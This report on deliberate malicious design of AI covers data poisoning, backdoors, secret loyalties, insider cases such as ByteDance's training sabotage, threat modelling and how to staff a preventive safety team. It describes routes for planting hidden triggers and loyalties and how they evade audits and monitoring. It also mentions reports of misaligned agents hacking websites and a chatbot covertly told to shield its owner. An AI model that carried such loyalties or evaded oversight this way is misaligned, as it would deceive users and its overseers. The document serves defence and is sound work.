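# Preparing against the deliberate design of harmful AI: preventive safety teams, cybersecurity methods and red-team exercises

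## What malicious design of AI is, and the cases on record

Malicious design means deliberately making or altering an AI system to do harm or covertly serve someone's interests. The person responsible might be a junior programmer, a chief executive, a foreign intelligence officer or a stranger who has downloaded the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers plant material in public code repositories that a leading American company uses to train its coding assistant. The assistant writes sound software for most customers but inserts subtle security flaws into projects that look American, and the company takes nine months to discover this.

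No maliciously designed AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe. The recorded cases are few and mostly small, and several depend on facts that only the company involved could confirm.

### Misuse and accident

Malicious design is different from misuse, though people often confuse the two. A fraudster who asks an ordinary chatbot to polish a phishing email is misusing a product that works as its developer built it. Someone who uses prompts to get a chatbot to break its rules is also misusing it. Someone who retrains the chatbot so that it no longer follows those rules has changed the system itself, which is malicious design if the aim was harm.

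Malicious design also differs from harmful behaviour that nobody intended. A model may give dangerous medical advice because its training examples were poor, or pursue a badly specified goal in a way its developers never foresaw. The damage can be just as bad, but accidental faults are easier to defend against because more testing will generally find more of them. Someone who plants a fault may know which tests are coming and design the fault to evade them.

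Other writers draw these lines differently. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This covers both criminals who use AI as a tool and those who tamper with somebody else's AI. Banerjee and Aarne borrow the narrower idea of integrity (keeping systems uncorrupted) from information security, which distinguishes it from confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping systems running). They define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. The word "secret" is important because a chief executive can authorise almost any modification.

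### How a model is made, and where someone can alter it

To build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers first gather an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, most of it written by strangers. They then filter out what they consider useless or harmful. An attacker may be able to interfere at this stage without access to the company, by publishing something that the company later collects.

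In the next stage, initial training, software feeds the text to the model in pieces and adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves, to make it better at predicting what follows. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised processors (GPUs). The people who write the training code, run the machines or share the storage can all affect the result. Training runs this large also break down without anyone interfering, so sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary fault.

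The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as answers to imitate and human ratings of its replies, to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs far less than initial training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

The company adds a system prompt before each conversation, containing written instructions that users do not normally see. The prompt might set the model's tone, list forbidden subjects or specify which sources it should trust. An employee with the right permissions can change the prompt in minutes without altering the model's weights. The change reaches every user at once and can be undone just as quickly.

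In the last stage, deployment, the company puts the model on its servers and connects it to search engines, company databases or other tools. An attacker with access at this stage could swap in different weights or tamper with the tools. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can alter their own copies and pass them on.

Much of this resembles ordinary software, but a model's behaviour is harder to inspect. Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions that a reviewer can read line by line, while a model learns its behaviour from data and stores it across billions of numbers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who poisons the data may leave no obvious trace in the finished system.

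### Backdoors, poisoned data and secret loyalties

In data poisoning, an attacker places examples in the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase or a certain kind of file. Poisoned data can produce a backdoor, but so can an insider who fine-tunes the model directly. In the invented 2028 case, the attackers use poisoned data to create a backdoor triggered by signs of American software.

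A secret loyalty is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, its principal, which could be a person, a company or a state. A narrow loyalty may be hard to tell from a backdoor, because the model does one fixed thing that helps the principal when a trigger appears. A model with a broad loyalty would need no trigger. It would look for opportunities to help the principal in any conversation or task and choose how to do so.

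Banerjee and Aarne also separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes the model work for the attacker. They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to detect because performance tests should show the drop. The form of subversion that worries them least is crude political bias, which ordinary evaluations can detect. They regard simple backdoors as already feasible. They judged that sophisticated secret loyalties were still beyond the models of the time, which lacked the situational awareness and independence to scheme for someone. They thought this could change in the near future, and similar judgements have tended to become outdated.

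### Where the idea comes from

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made an early attempt to treat deliberate harm as a separate category of AI risk. He sorted dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment. The examples in the table are shortened from his.

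| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone with access sabotages the software or supplies unsafe training data | A hacker modifies the system, or someone orders it to do harm |
| By mistake | Designers leave bugs or choose the wrong goals | The system misreads a command, or an old bug surfaces |
| Environment | A complete AI arrives from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray or hardware defect flips a stored bit |
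| Independently | The system develops its own goals while improving itself | A superhuman system behaves well for years, then turns |

Some parts of the scheme have dated more than others. Few organisations need a plan for the signal from space, but the first cell is close to a modern insider threat. Yampolskiy's examples include a programmer, a tester and even a janitor. The cell beside it covers both tampering with a system and giving it harmful orders. This report would count the latter as misuse, because an order doesn't change the system itself.

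Yampolskiy considered deliberate malevolence the most dangerous cause of harmful AI and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault as well. He also argued that engineers won't remove a danger the designer wants, in answer to sceptics who say that the predicted dangers of AI are side effects which engineers may yet avoid. Both points seem right about the worst case, but he offers no data on how often someone will try or how often they will succeed. He saw little that anyone could do about deliberate cases once AI became widespread, at least until the law made it a crime to create malevolent AI.

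He recognized that the word "malevolent" is hard to apply. A system that faithfully enforces one society's values may look evil to another, and it is hard to say where an improved weapon ends and a malevolent AI begins. Looking for concealment avoids some of this difficulty, because people who disagree about values can still agree that a model secretly serves someone. It doesn't help with a weapon whose owner is open about what it does.

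A year later he took the subject further with Federico Pistono, an independent researcher, in *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016). The paper starts from computer security, where specialists publish attacks as well as defences, and work on each informs the other. AI safety had hundreds of papers on building a safe machine but, as far as the two knew, none on how someone might build a malevolent one. They wanted researchers to study the attacker's side too.

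Their list of eleven possible perpetrators includes militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical AI safety researchers who need to justify their funding. They call the list far from comprehensive and do not rank it, so it is little help in deciding which actors matter most today. It also omits resentful employees, which is unfortunate given later events.

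They argue that secrecy and a lack of oversight by qualified experts make malicious projects easier. They favour a board to review research proposals, and they expect a malicious group to try to undermine it by spreading doubt or persuading a small state to stay out of any treaty. Closed, proprietary software lets a group work unobserved behind trade-secret law or claims of national security, though they concede that open code would help less skilled attackers turn a safe product into a harmful one. The dispute over open code has sharpened since.

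Pistono and Yampolskiy's argument rests almost entirely on analogies and hypothetical scenarios. They examine no real attack on an AI system, and they reach many of their warnings by inverting standard safety advice. Some of the danger signs they list, such as connecting a system to the internet without testing it, describe careless designers better than malicious ones. The analogy with computer security is also weak in one respect. Publishing a software flaw is defensible largely because the maker can usually fix it, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of hard drives. Pistono and Yampolskiy were aware of a similar problem. They withheld details that would help an attacker and that defenders could not quickly fix, and they asked colleagues to publish solutions before publishing dangerous code. The paper makes a reasonable case for studying malicious design,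 but it cannot establish how large the problem is.

Brundage and colleagues took a more practical approach, leaving superintelligence aside and considering only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. Their report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and has 26 authors, including Yampolskiy. One of its four main recommendations was to find good methods in fields with more experience of technology that can be used for good or harm, especially computer security, and apply them to AI.

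They gave red teaming as an example. A red team plays the attacker and plans and carries out attacks on its own organisation, within limits that prevent lasting damage; a blue team, if there is one, tries to respond. Workshop participants thought red teaming was clearly valuable for AI, and the report urges developers to use it extensively, especially for critical systems. It also proposes work on confidential channels for reporting flaws and on mathematical proof that a system has certain properties. The report fairly describes itself as exploratory, since its support for red teaming rests on the judgement of experienced people, with no measurement of whether the exercises reduce harm in AI.

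### The cases on record

The fullest account of interference with model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training that summer. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) quotes the company as saying that its online operations and other commercial projects were unaffected, and that claims about 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. An internal notice in November, described in UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, dated the interference to June and July. ByteDance said the intern resented how his team allocated resources, and wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training runs. The company dismissed him in August and later sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million) and a public apology,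 according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

The intern, Tian Keyu, at first denied everything and blamed another intern, according to ByteDance insiders. In October 2026 he admitted part of it. ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, citing an interview with Bloomberg, reports that he admitted shutting down a program another intern was running, in order to free computing power for other researchers. It also reports that a court found him in breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and deprived him of all his wages. ByteDance had sought sixteen times that amount in damages. The finding of breach does not by itself establish the wider story of sabotage.

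The broader allegations come from former colleagues, who published their own long technical report the same month. According to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), they accuse Tian of tampering with several projects from March to the end of July 2024, in ways that looked like hardware problems. They also say he attended the daily meetings where engineers discussed what to check next. Huxiu warns that this is one side's account and that Tian had not publicly answered it. On a podcast, he said the whole affair lasted ten days and involved about five shutdowns. Accounts of the duration therefore differ, at ten days, two months or nearly five months. The appeal judgment is not public.

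Even the worst version of events describes only sabotage. The colleagues describe ruined training runs, and nothing in Huxiu's account suggests that Tian gave a model a backdoor or a hidden loyalty. The useful part for a defender is the company's own, more modest claim that an intern with a grievance interfered with training over two months.

A second Chinese case is better established but less relevant to design, because the culprit destroyed AI work and did not redesign it. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer in Beijing used an old login to enter a server cluster after his department had moved off it, and ran a command that deleted 89 terabytes of another department's AI data and models. Maintenance staff stopped it seventeen hours later. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the storage space for an acquaintance's model. A court sentenced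 him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

The DeepSeek case is closer to the subject but much harder to check. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. By their account, he placed text in public code repositories, the model's developers trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. If so, one outsider altered a leading model without accessing the company's systems. The report is plausible, but the source they cite is an account co-written by Pliny, who is an interested party. Confirming it would require examining R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not released, to establish that the planted text was there and that it caused the behaviour.

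Elon Musk's company xAI has itself acknowledged unapproved changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added it without approval, thinking it would help, and the company removed it. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the prompt directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and it promised tighter controls.

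Both changes are established, but the claim that they were unauthorised comes from xAI, and outsiders have had no way to test it. The February instruction quietly shielded two powerful men from criticism, as a secret loyalty would, yet the explanation given is that a misguided employee added it. Both changes were crude enough for users to notice. Someone who wanted to stay hidden would probably have avoided the system prompt, or at least written a less conspicuous instruction.

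In July 2025 users found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended. By its account, the model had information about which company made it and searched for Musk's opinions because he runs that company. That may well be true, but a developer who had deliberately trained the model to defer to Musk could have produced the same searches and offered the same explanation. An investigator would need the training data, the instructions and a reliable history of who had changed them, since reading more of Grok's answers would not settle the question.

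## Working out who could do it and how

Too few cases are on record for an organisation to predict from them who might attack next, so it has to reason from who has access and what they might want. It usually does this with a threat model, a written account of possible attackers, their access, their aims and the routes they could take.

To write a threat model, the organisation lists the actors and notes each one's access, skill and motive, and what each would lose if caught. It then lists the harms those actors could want, traces the routes to each harm and ranks them. No organisation has the resources to guard every route, so it finally decides which to leave unprotected for now. It should also record that decision, because an unrecorded gap looks the same as an oversight.

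### The actors and what they have

Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of actor, and their list is a reasonable place to start. One of the four is a misaligned AI agent, meaning a system with goals its developers did not intend.

| Actor | Access | Skill and resources | Motive | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Break-ins, recruited staff, compromised suppliers | Very high, with few limits on money | Rivalry, intelligence, sabotage | Diplomatic damage, sanctions, retaliation |
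| Insider | Direct access to training systems and data | High, within one person's permissions and expertise | Ideology, grievance, foreign recruitment | Prosecution, civil claims |
| Misaligned AI agent | Direct access to training systems and data | Varies with the model | Goals that emerged in training | Retraining or shutdown |
| Terrorist group | Public data that developers collect | Moderate, with little money | Political aims, military advantage | Military retaliation, prosecution |

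They rate states as the most likely attackers. They think insiders and terrorists are moderately likely to try, and expect terrorists to succeed less often than states. They leave out criminal gangs because stealing a model's weights or holding data to ransom pays better than secretly altering a model. No attack statistics support this ranking. The better-documented cases don't involve a state, but attacks by a competent intelligence service are the least likely to be documented.

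The insider row is too broad and should be split into separate rows for junior engineers and executives. A junior engineer on a training team handles the data and weights every day. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on hidden triggers, points out that an insider with legitimate access doesn't need the elaborate intrusion that an outsider would. An executive may never touch the training code, but can often override a security control, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

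The legal risk to insiders is also less certain than it appears in the table. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether American computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

Most organisations will also need to list contractors, firms that sell training data, former staff whose logins still work, and users if the developer trains on their ratings. A company that adapts somebody else's model should add the supplier.

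AI agents complicate the access column even if none of them is misaligned. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. Someone who can instruct such agents may be able to change things he couldn't change with his own login. The threat model should therefore record what each person's agents can change, as well as what the person can.

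### What they could want

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage (making a model worse) from subversion (making it serve the attacker), and the two suit different actors. A rival state might want sabotage, so that a competitor's model reasons less well or costs more to run. Banerjee and Aarne think this unlikely until AI becomes more important to weapons, and they cite the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme as an example of what states have targeted before. Subversion offers a state more, because it could make a coding assistant weaken government software or an autonomous drone fail to attack anything that carries a certain marking. An executive might want a model that quietly shapes public opinion or policy in his favour.

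Banerjee and Aarne expect tests to reveal sabotage, but that holds only for a finished model. They exclude bugs in the training infrastructure that slow development without altering the model, though they call such attacks quite plausible. The ByteDance intern's interference was much closer to this kind of attack. An organisation that trains its own models shouldn't exclude them.

Some harms require no change to the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes the possibility that people inside AI companies could use advanced internal models for bioweapons development or large cyberattacks, and describes the models as valuable targets for theft and sabotage. Theft and misuse belong in the threat model even though they are not malicious design, because the people who could design a harmful model could also commit them through the same access, and because preventing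 them draws on the same budget.

### How far a secret loyalty could reach

Secret loyalties, the worst form of subversion, vary widely. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places them on two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises.

The first dimension is how broadly the loyalty activates, from a trigger fixed in advance to the model's own continual judgement of when to act. The second is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one action the attacker specified to whatever it thinks would help its principal most. The dimensions are independent, at least in theory. A password could trigger a model to do whatever it thought best, and a model that continually judged when to act could be limited to one action.

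In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger gave narrow loyalties to models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The models favoured the principal when a user both supported the principal and showed extreme intent, such as an interest in political violence. Auditors who could only converse with the models usually missed the loyalty, but did somewhat better once they knew who the principal was. An unreviewed post, *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, reports a wider range of actions in one 1.5-billion-parameter model with a single principal, so the range of demonstrated behaviour may be growing.

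Broad secret loyalties are still conjecture, since no published experiment has produced a model that looks for its own opportunities across unfamiliar tasks, keeps its loyalty through months of further training and passes it to a successor. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee worries most about loyalties that are broad on at least one dimension. He thinks models already understand a principal's goals well enough, or soon will, but it is unclear whether they would learn the intended loyalty. An attacker who trained a model to favour Kim Jong Un on Korean matters might get one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the secret loyalty. Banerjee notes that existing experiments did not produce this spillover. But they planted simple loyalties, so they are weak evidence about complicated ones.

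### Tracing the routes

Once the organisation has listed the actors and harms, it can take one harm and work backwards, asking what the attacker would have to change, who can change it, and where somebody might notice. In Banerjee and Aarne's invented 2028 attack, intelligence officers first steal engineers' logins to study the company's data filters, and only then use an outside website to publish material designed to pass them. The best place to interrupt this attack may be the access to the filters rather than the website, but a company could easily treat the filters as ordinary engineering code.

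Every actor in the table can add documents to public training data, and a few hundred can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. But an attacker cannot control whether those documents survive filtering, get selected or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such an indirect method can produce a sophisticated loyalty.

Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs an insider. With an insider's help, the attacker can also see the filters and aim more precisely. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully because the companies expect poisoned data to come from the internet. Attackers don't need an insider to manipulate user ratings, since coordinated users could push a model in some direction by rewarding the answers they want.

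Crude changes to the weights are easier to catch, because performance falls suddenly compared with earlier saved copies. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone replacing the whole model with a poisoned copy. Changing the system prompt is even more direct, as the Grok cases showed, though a visible change in behaviour may expose it quickly.

The organisation should list who can use each route, by name or job title. A route open to anyone needs filters and tests. If only a dozen employees can use a route, the organisation can control their access and check their changes.

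### Why executives and states come high on the list

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and co-authors, Forethought, 2025) argues that the leaders of AI projects are the most worrying principals. Today, planting a loyalty in a prominent model takes a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. Once AI systems can do AI research, an executive could order them to plant the loyalty. If AI systems have also replaced the human developers, few people would be left to notice. The altered models would help build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until a government or army bought a system that served the executive.

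They also see government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries as possible principals. Banerjee gives states more weight, and expects several of them to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. He also worries about executives because they can use versions of a model without the usual refusals, can get round monitoring, and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

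This is a good argument about opportunity, but it offers much less evidence about how many executives or states would try. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as warnings about powerful executives without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, since its cars carried software that behaved differently during emissions tests, but three corporate scandals aren't enough to estimate how often executives at AI companies would try something similar.

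The argument also depends on the research systems obeying the order, the loyalty surviving later training, and auditors missing it. Customers can make the loyalty harder to miss by buying from several developers and having the models check each other's work, because one principal is unlikely to have reached every company. Banerjee makes this point himself, but he thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, which would leave no equally capable models to check its work.

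The defender at least has a fairly short list of suspects. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority principals, covering senior officials in adversarial and allied states and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider with access to training counts. Auditors could test for loyalty to each person. These numbers are rough guesses, though. The list also doesn't identify which employee might do the work, since an obscure engineer with no ambitions of his own may be acting for someone on it.

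### Whether to spend money on this now

A sceptic can make a good case for spending elsewhere by citing what worried researchers concede. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet scheme for an attacker, and Banerjee expects attackers to wait. Davidson and his colleagues wrote in April 2025 that giving a prominent model a loyalty without being noticed would be very difficult at that time. Alfie Lamerton and Joe Kwon describe their work for MATS (*Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*), a research training programme, as preparation for when catastrophic loyalties "become possible in the future". By contrast, theft and ordinary sabotage are already happening. The TrojAI report cites US charges that a Google employee stole AI trade secrets to start a company in China.

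The sceptic is right about what to fund first. Access limits, reliable logs and a second person's approval for sensitive changes hinder a thief, a saboteur and someone planting a loyalty, so a company can pay for them without settling the dispute. Some other measures don't protect against all three. For example, a system that stops weights from leaving the building doesn't stop an authorised person from altering them there.

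The case for putting off everything else is weaker, because conditions are changing quickly. Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* puts the danger point at when AI matches human experts at AI research. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figures are Anthropic's own, and people there still set the broad direction and make the major decisions. But human review is already thin, with people reading about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's automated monitors flag each week.

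The judgement that models lack the independence to scheme also looks dated. Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned agents have tried to hack government websites and outside companies, and that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Neither finding demonstrates loyalty to a principal, but they make it risky for a leading developer to wait until someone demonstrates a broad loyalty before starting work on detecting one.

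### Counting the people with access

Ranking also requires some idea of how likely an attempt is. Suppose 200 people at a company can alter training, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance (an invented rate) of trying something malicious in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the company limits this access to 20 people, the chance falls to about 1%. Over five years, the figures would be about 39% and 5%.

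Nobody knows how often people who have the chance to corrupt an AI model try to do so. Companies don't publish how many people have had the chance, and counts of known attempts leave out anyone who was never caught or whose employer dismissed them quietly. Even an accurate rate from past years could mislead, because people have more reason to corrupt a more powerful model.

If the rate of attempts is the same in both groups, 200 people will on average produce ten times as many attempts as 20, whatever that rate is. When attempts are rare, the chance of at least one is also about ten times higher. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, it is about 1% for the larger group and 0.1% for the smaller. At 1 in 200, the chances are 63% and 9.5%, a difference of less than seven times, because the larger group is already more likely than not to contain someone who tries.

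The condition about equal rates may well not hold. The 20 who keep their access could be the most senior people, with the most to gain, and a foreign intelligence service that once had 200 possible recruits would concentrate on those 20. If their rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 200, the chance of an attempt would be back at 9.5% and the cut would have achieved nothing by this measure. Such a rise seems unlikely among ordinary staff, but less so among executives. The company would also have to count AI agents, because cutting 200 people to 20 achieves little if the other 180 can still ask an agent to make the change.

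### What to leave for later

A small firm that fine-tunes a published model to answer customers' questions could reasonably leave defenses against broad secret loyalties out of this year's budget, because it can't inspect the original training and its model has little power to advance anyone's plans. It should still protect its fine-tuning data and system prompt, and limit what the model can do if the supplier's version is compromised. A leading developer whose agents help build the next model has much less excuse for leaving out defenses against secret loyalties.

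When an organisation leaves something out, it should record why, who accepted the risk and what event would make it reconsider. For the small firm, that event might be a contract with a defence ministry or a plan to let the model write and release software unsupervised. A developer might reconsider when agents can start a training run, or change its data, without a person's approval.

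## Forming the safety team: when, with whom and with what powers

Someone has to keep the threat model current and close the routes to malicious design that it lists. In a small firm, this may take one engineer a day a week. A large developer needs a preventive safety team, a standing group that finds and closes these routes before anyone uses them. The difficult decisions are how soon to set up the team and what it can do when a senior manager disagrees with it.

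### The case for starting early

Access is easier to restrict while few people have it. Moving the training code somewhere private annoys two or three colleagues in a company of ten, but in a company of several thousand, other teams' tools depend on that code and every restriction breaks somebody's work. According to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in autumn 2026, OpenAI stored most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Its density may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the shared one does not contain its models' weights.

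A tampered model may also help to build its successors. Developers use current models to write training code and examples for the next model and to grade its answers. If they discover a hidden loyalty a year later, they have to suspect everything the tampered model helped produce. They can go back to an earlier copy only if they know which copies have not been tampered with.

To know that, they need a provenance record, which is a tamper-evident history of where data, code and weights came from and who changed them. Nobody can properly reconstruct this history afterwards. A complete record might have settled the dispute over how long ByteDance's former intern interfered with training.

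There are also reasons to wait. A start-up that may not exist next year gains little from an approvals committee, and rules written for one training method may not suit the next. Competition also encourages delay. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

### Evidence from ordinary software

People who argue for early security work often point to software engineering, where the evidence is better than in AI but still not very good.

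In 2004 Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its products. The programme adds security work to every stage of development, from training programmers at the start to a final review before release. Microsoft later reported 66 disclosed vulnerabilities in Windows Vista during its first year, 45% fewer than the 119 for Windows XP, which it had built before the programme existed. The three-year count for its database software, SQL Server, fell by 91%, from 34 in the 2000 edition to 3 in the 2005 edition.

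These figures compare different products from different years. Microsoft did not adjust them for the number of people using each product or for how hard outside researchers looked for flaws, and it had no similar product developed without the programme for comparison. The fall for SQL Server is probably too large for these factors to explain fully. But the programme changed late stages of development as well as early ones, so the figures support having a security programme without showing how much of the benefit came from starting early. They also mostly count mistakes, and security training does not stop a programmer from leaving a flaw on purpose.

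The belief about timing has been tested more directly. Software engineers have long held that a fault takes far more work to fix the later it is found, and textbook curves show the effort rising as much as a hundredfold before delivery. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this to one 1981 book and its related papers, which drew on large systems from the 1970s. They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose programmers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the stages at which each fault entered the software and was removed. To estimate the time each fix took, they divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of faults it removed.

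In almost every comparison, late fixes did not take significantly longer than early ones. A coding fault took a median of 10 minutes to fix in code review and 13 in system testing. The only significant increase was threefold, far less than a hundredfold. It was for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix when a programmer caught them in the requirements review and 24 when they were found in unit testing, where programmers test components separately.

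The projects were small, though, with medians of six people, two months and about 4,200 lines of code. All of them used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method from the institute that employed two of the four researchers. The data stop at delivery, so they leave out faults that customers found. Menzies and colleagues allow that delay may still be expensive in very large or high-assurance systems, and a training run at a leading AI company is more like those than like a two-month web project.

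The claim that a dollar spent now saves a hundred later is a poor argument for a safety team, because it was doubtful for ordinary software and neither study measured it for AI. But the case for early work against malicious design doesn't depend on that claim. Menzies and colleagues timed repairs to faults that someone had found and could fix, whereas stolen weights can't be recovered, a log that nobody kept can't be filled in later, and a well-made backdoor may never be found.

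This suggests that logs and narrow access should be in place before the first training run the company means to build on, because they are fairly easy to set up then and neither can be added to a run after it has finished. Specialist work on hidden loyalties can wait for the triggering event set out in the threat model.

### Mandate and people

The mandate should say in writing that the team looks for deliberate tampering by anyone, including executives. Otherwise the team is likely to end up doing other work that is also called AI safety. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with such testing. Some checked whether a system would produce terms from a list of banned words, and one list had four or five thousand terms. A tester could do this job perfectly without noticing that a colleague had altered the training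 data.

The mandate should also specify what the team can inspect without asking permission, including at least the training data and its filters, fine-tuning jobs, changes to the system prompt, and the lists of people and AI agents who can alter each. The team shouldn't approve routine changes, because it would then have to judge its own approvals.

Security engineers know how intruders get in and how to spot an altered log, but they may know little about data poisoning. Machine-learning engineers know more about it and can tell whether an unusual mix of training data is a plausible experiment or a cause for concern.

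An AI company may well forget to hire anyone who has investigated insiders. In October 2026 US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing that NDTV describes, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and they concern spying rather than tampering with a model. If they are true, the company might have learned a good deal from his searches but nothing from reviewing his code. An experienced investigator should also know not to read everybody's messages, which may be illegal and would drive away the colleagues whose tips the team depends on.

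Domain experts help where the harm is specialised, for example when the model will write software for a power grid, but they need to work with someone who knows the models. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed had worked on an AI therapy product with psychologists who did not know how generative AI worked. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but they often confused or dissatisfied users when an AI asked the questions.

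Knowing the models too well also causes problems. Another interviewee said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults along the same lines, and so ran into the defences the developers had prepared. A company can bring in an outsider for a few weeks each year, but this gives one more person access.

The team is an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service because it can see almost everything. Its members should be able to read data and logs but not change the weights, and someone outside the team should review what they look at.

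### Where the team belongs

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for managing risk using the three-lines-of-defence model, which separates the people who take risks from those who challenge them and those who check on both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would fill each role at an AI company.

When an engineer wants to change the fine-tuning data, the first line consists of the engineer, the colleague who must approve the change, and the research leads and executives above them. They are responsible for the risk. The second line, usually risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, writes the approval rule, helps people follow it and challenges them when they don't. The third line is internal audit. Its staff might check twenty approvals from the last quarter, find that the approver had approved fifteen of them within ten seconds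 each, and tell the board.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes internal audit as a department that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Outside directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives. Schuett adds that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, but warns that it slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

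A preventive safety team belongs mostly in the second line. Schuett advises large technology companies to expand their existing risk departments, because a new AI team could blur who is responsible. He thinks smaller laboratories, which usually have no such department, could create one. Even at a large company, a team dedicated to preventing malicious design seems worth some confusion about responsibility, because a department used to lawsuits and bad publicity would struggle to read a training log. One named executive should answer for the team. Because the threat model also includes executives, the team's head should meet the audit committee regularly without that executive present, and the company should need the board's consent to dismiss the head.

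In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisations followed the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is slightly more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the survey measured only managers' perceptions, and only of ordinary business risks.

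Critics say that dividing responsibility among several people leaves no one accountable, and that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. A bank can often tolerate the second problem because most traders aren't trying to deceive the risk department. But the safety team's job is to catch someone who is hiding something, so it has to take its data directly from the training systems rather than rely on the reports that projects submit.

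### Three existing teams

None of the best-known teams at AI companies quite fits this description. Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, is the closest to ordinary security work. In early 2025 its members published lessons from testing more than 100 of the company's AI products.

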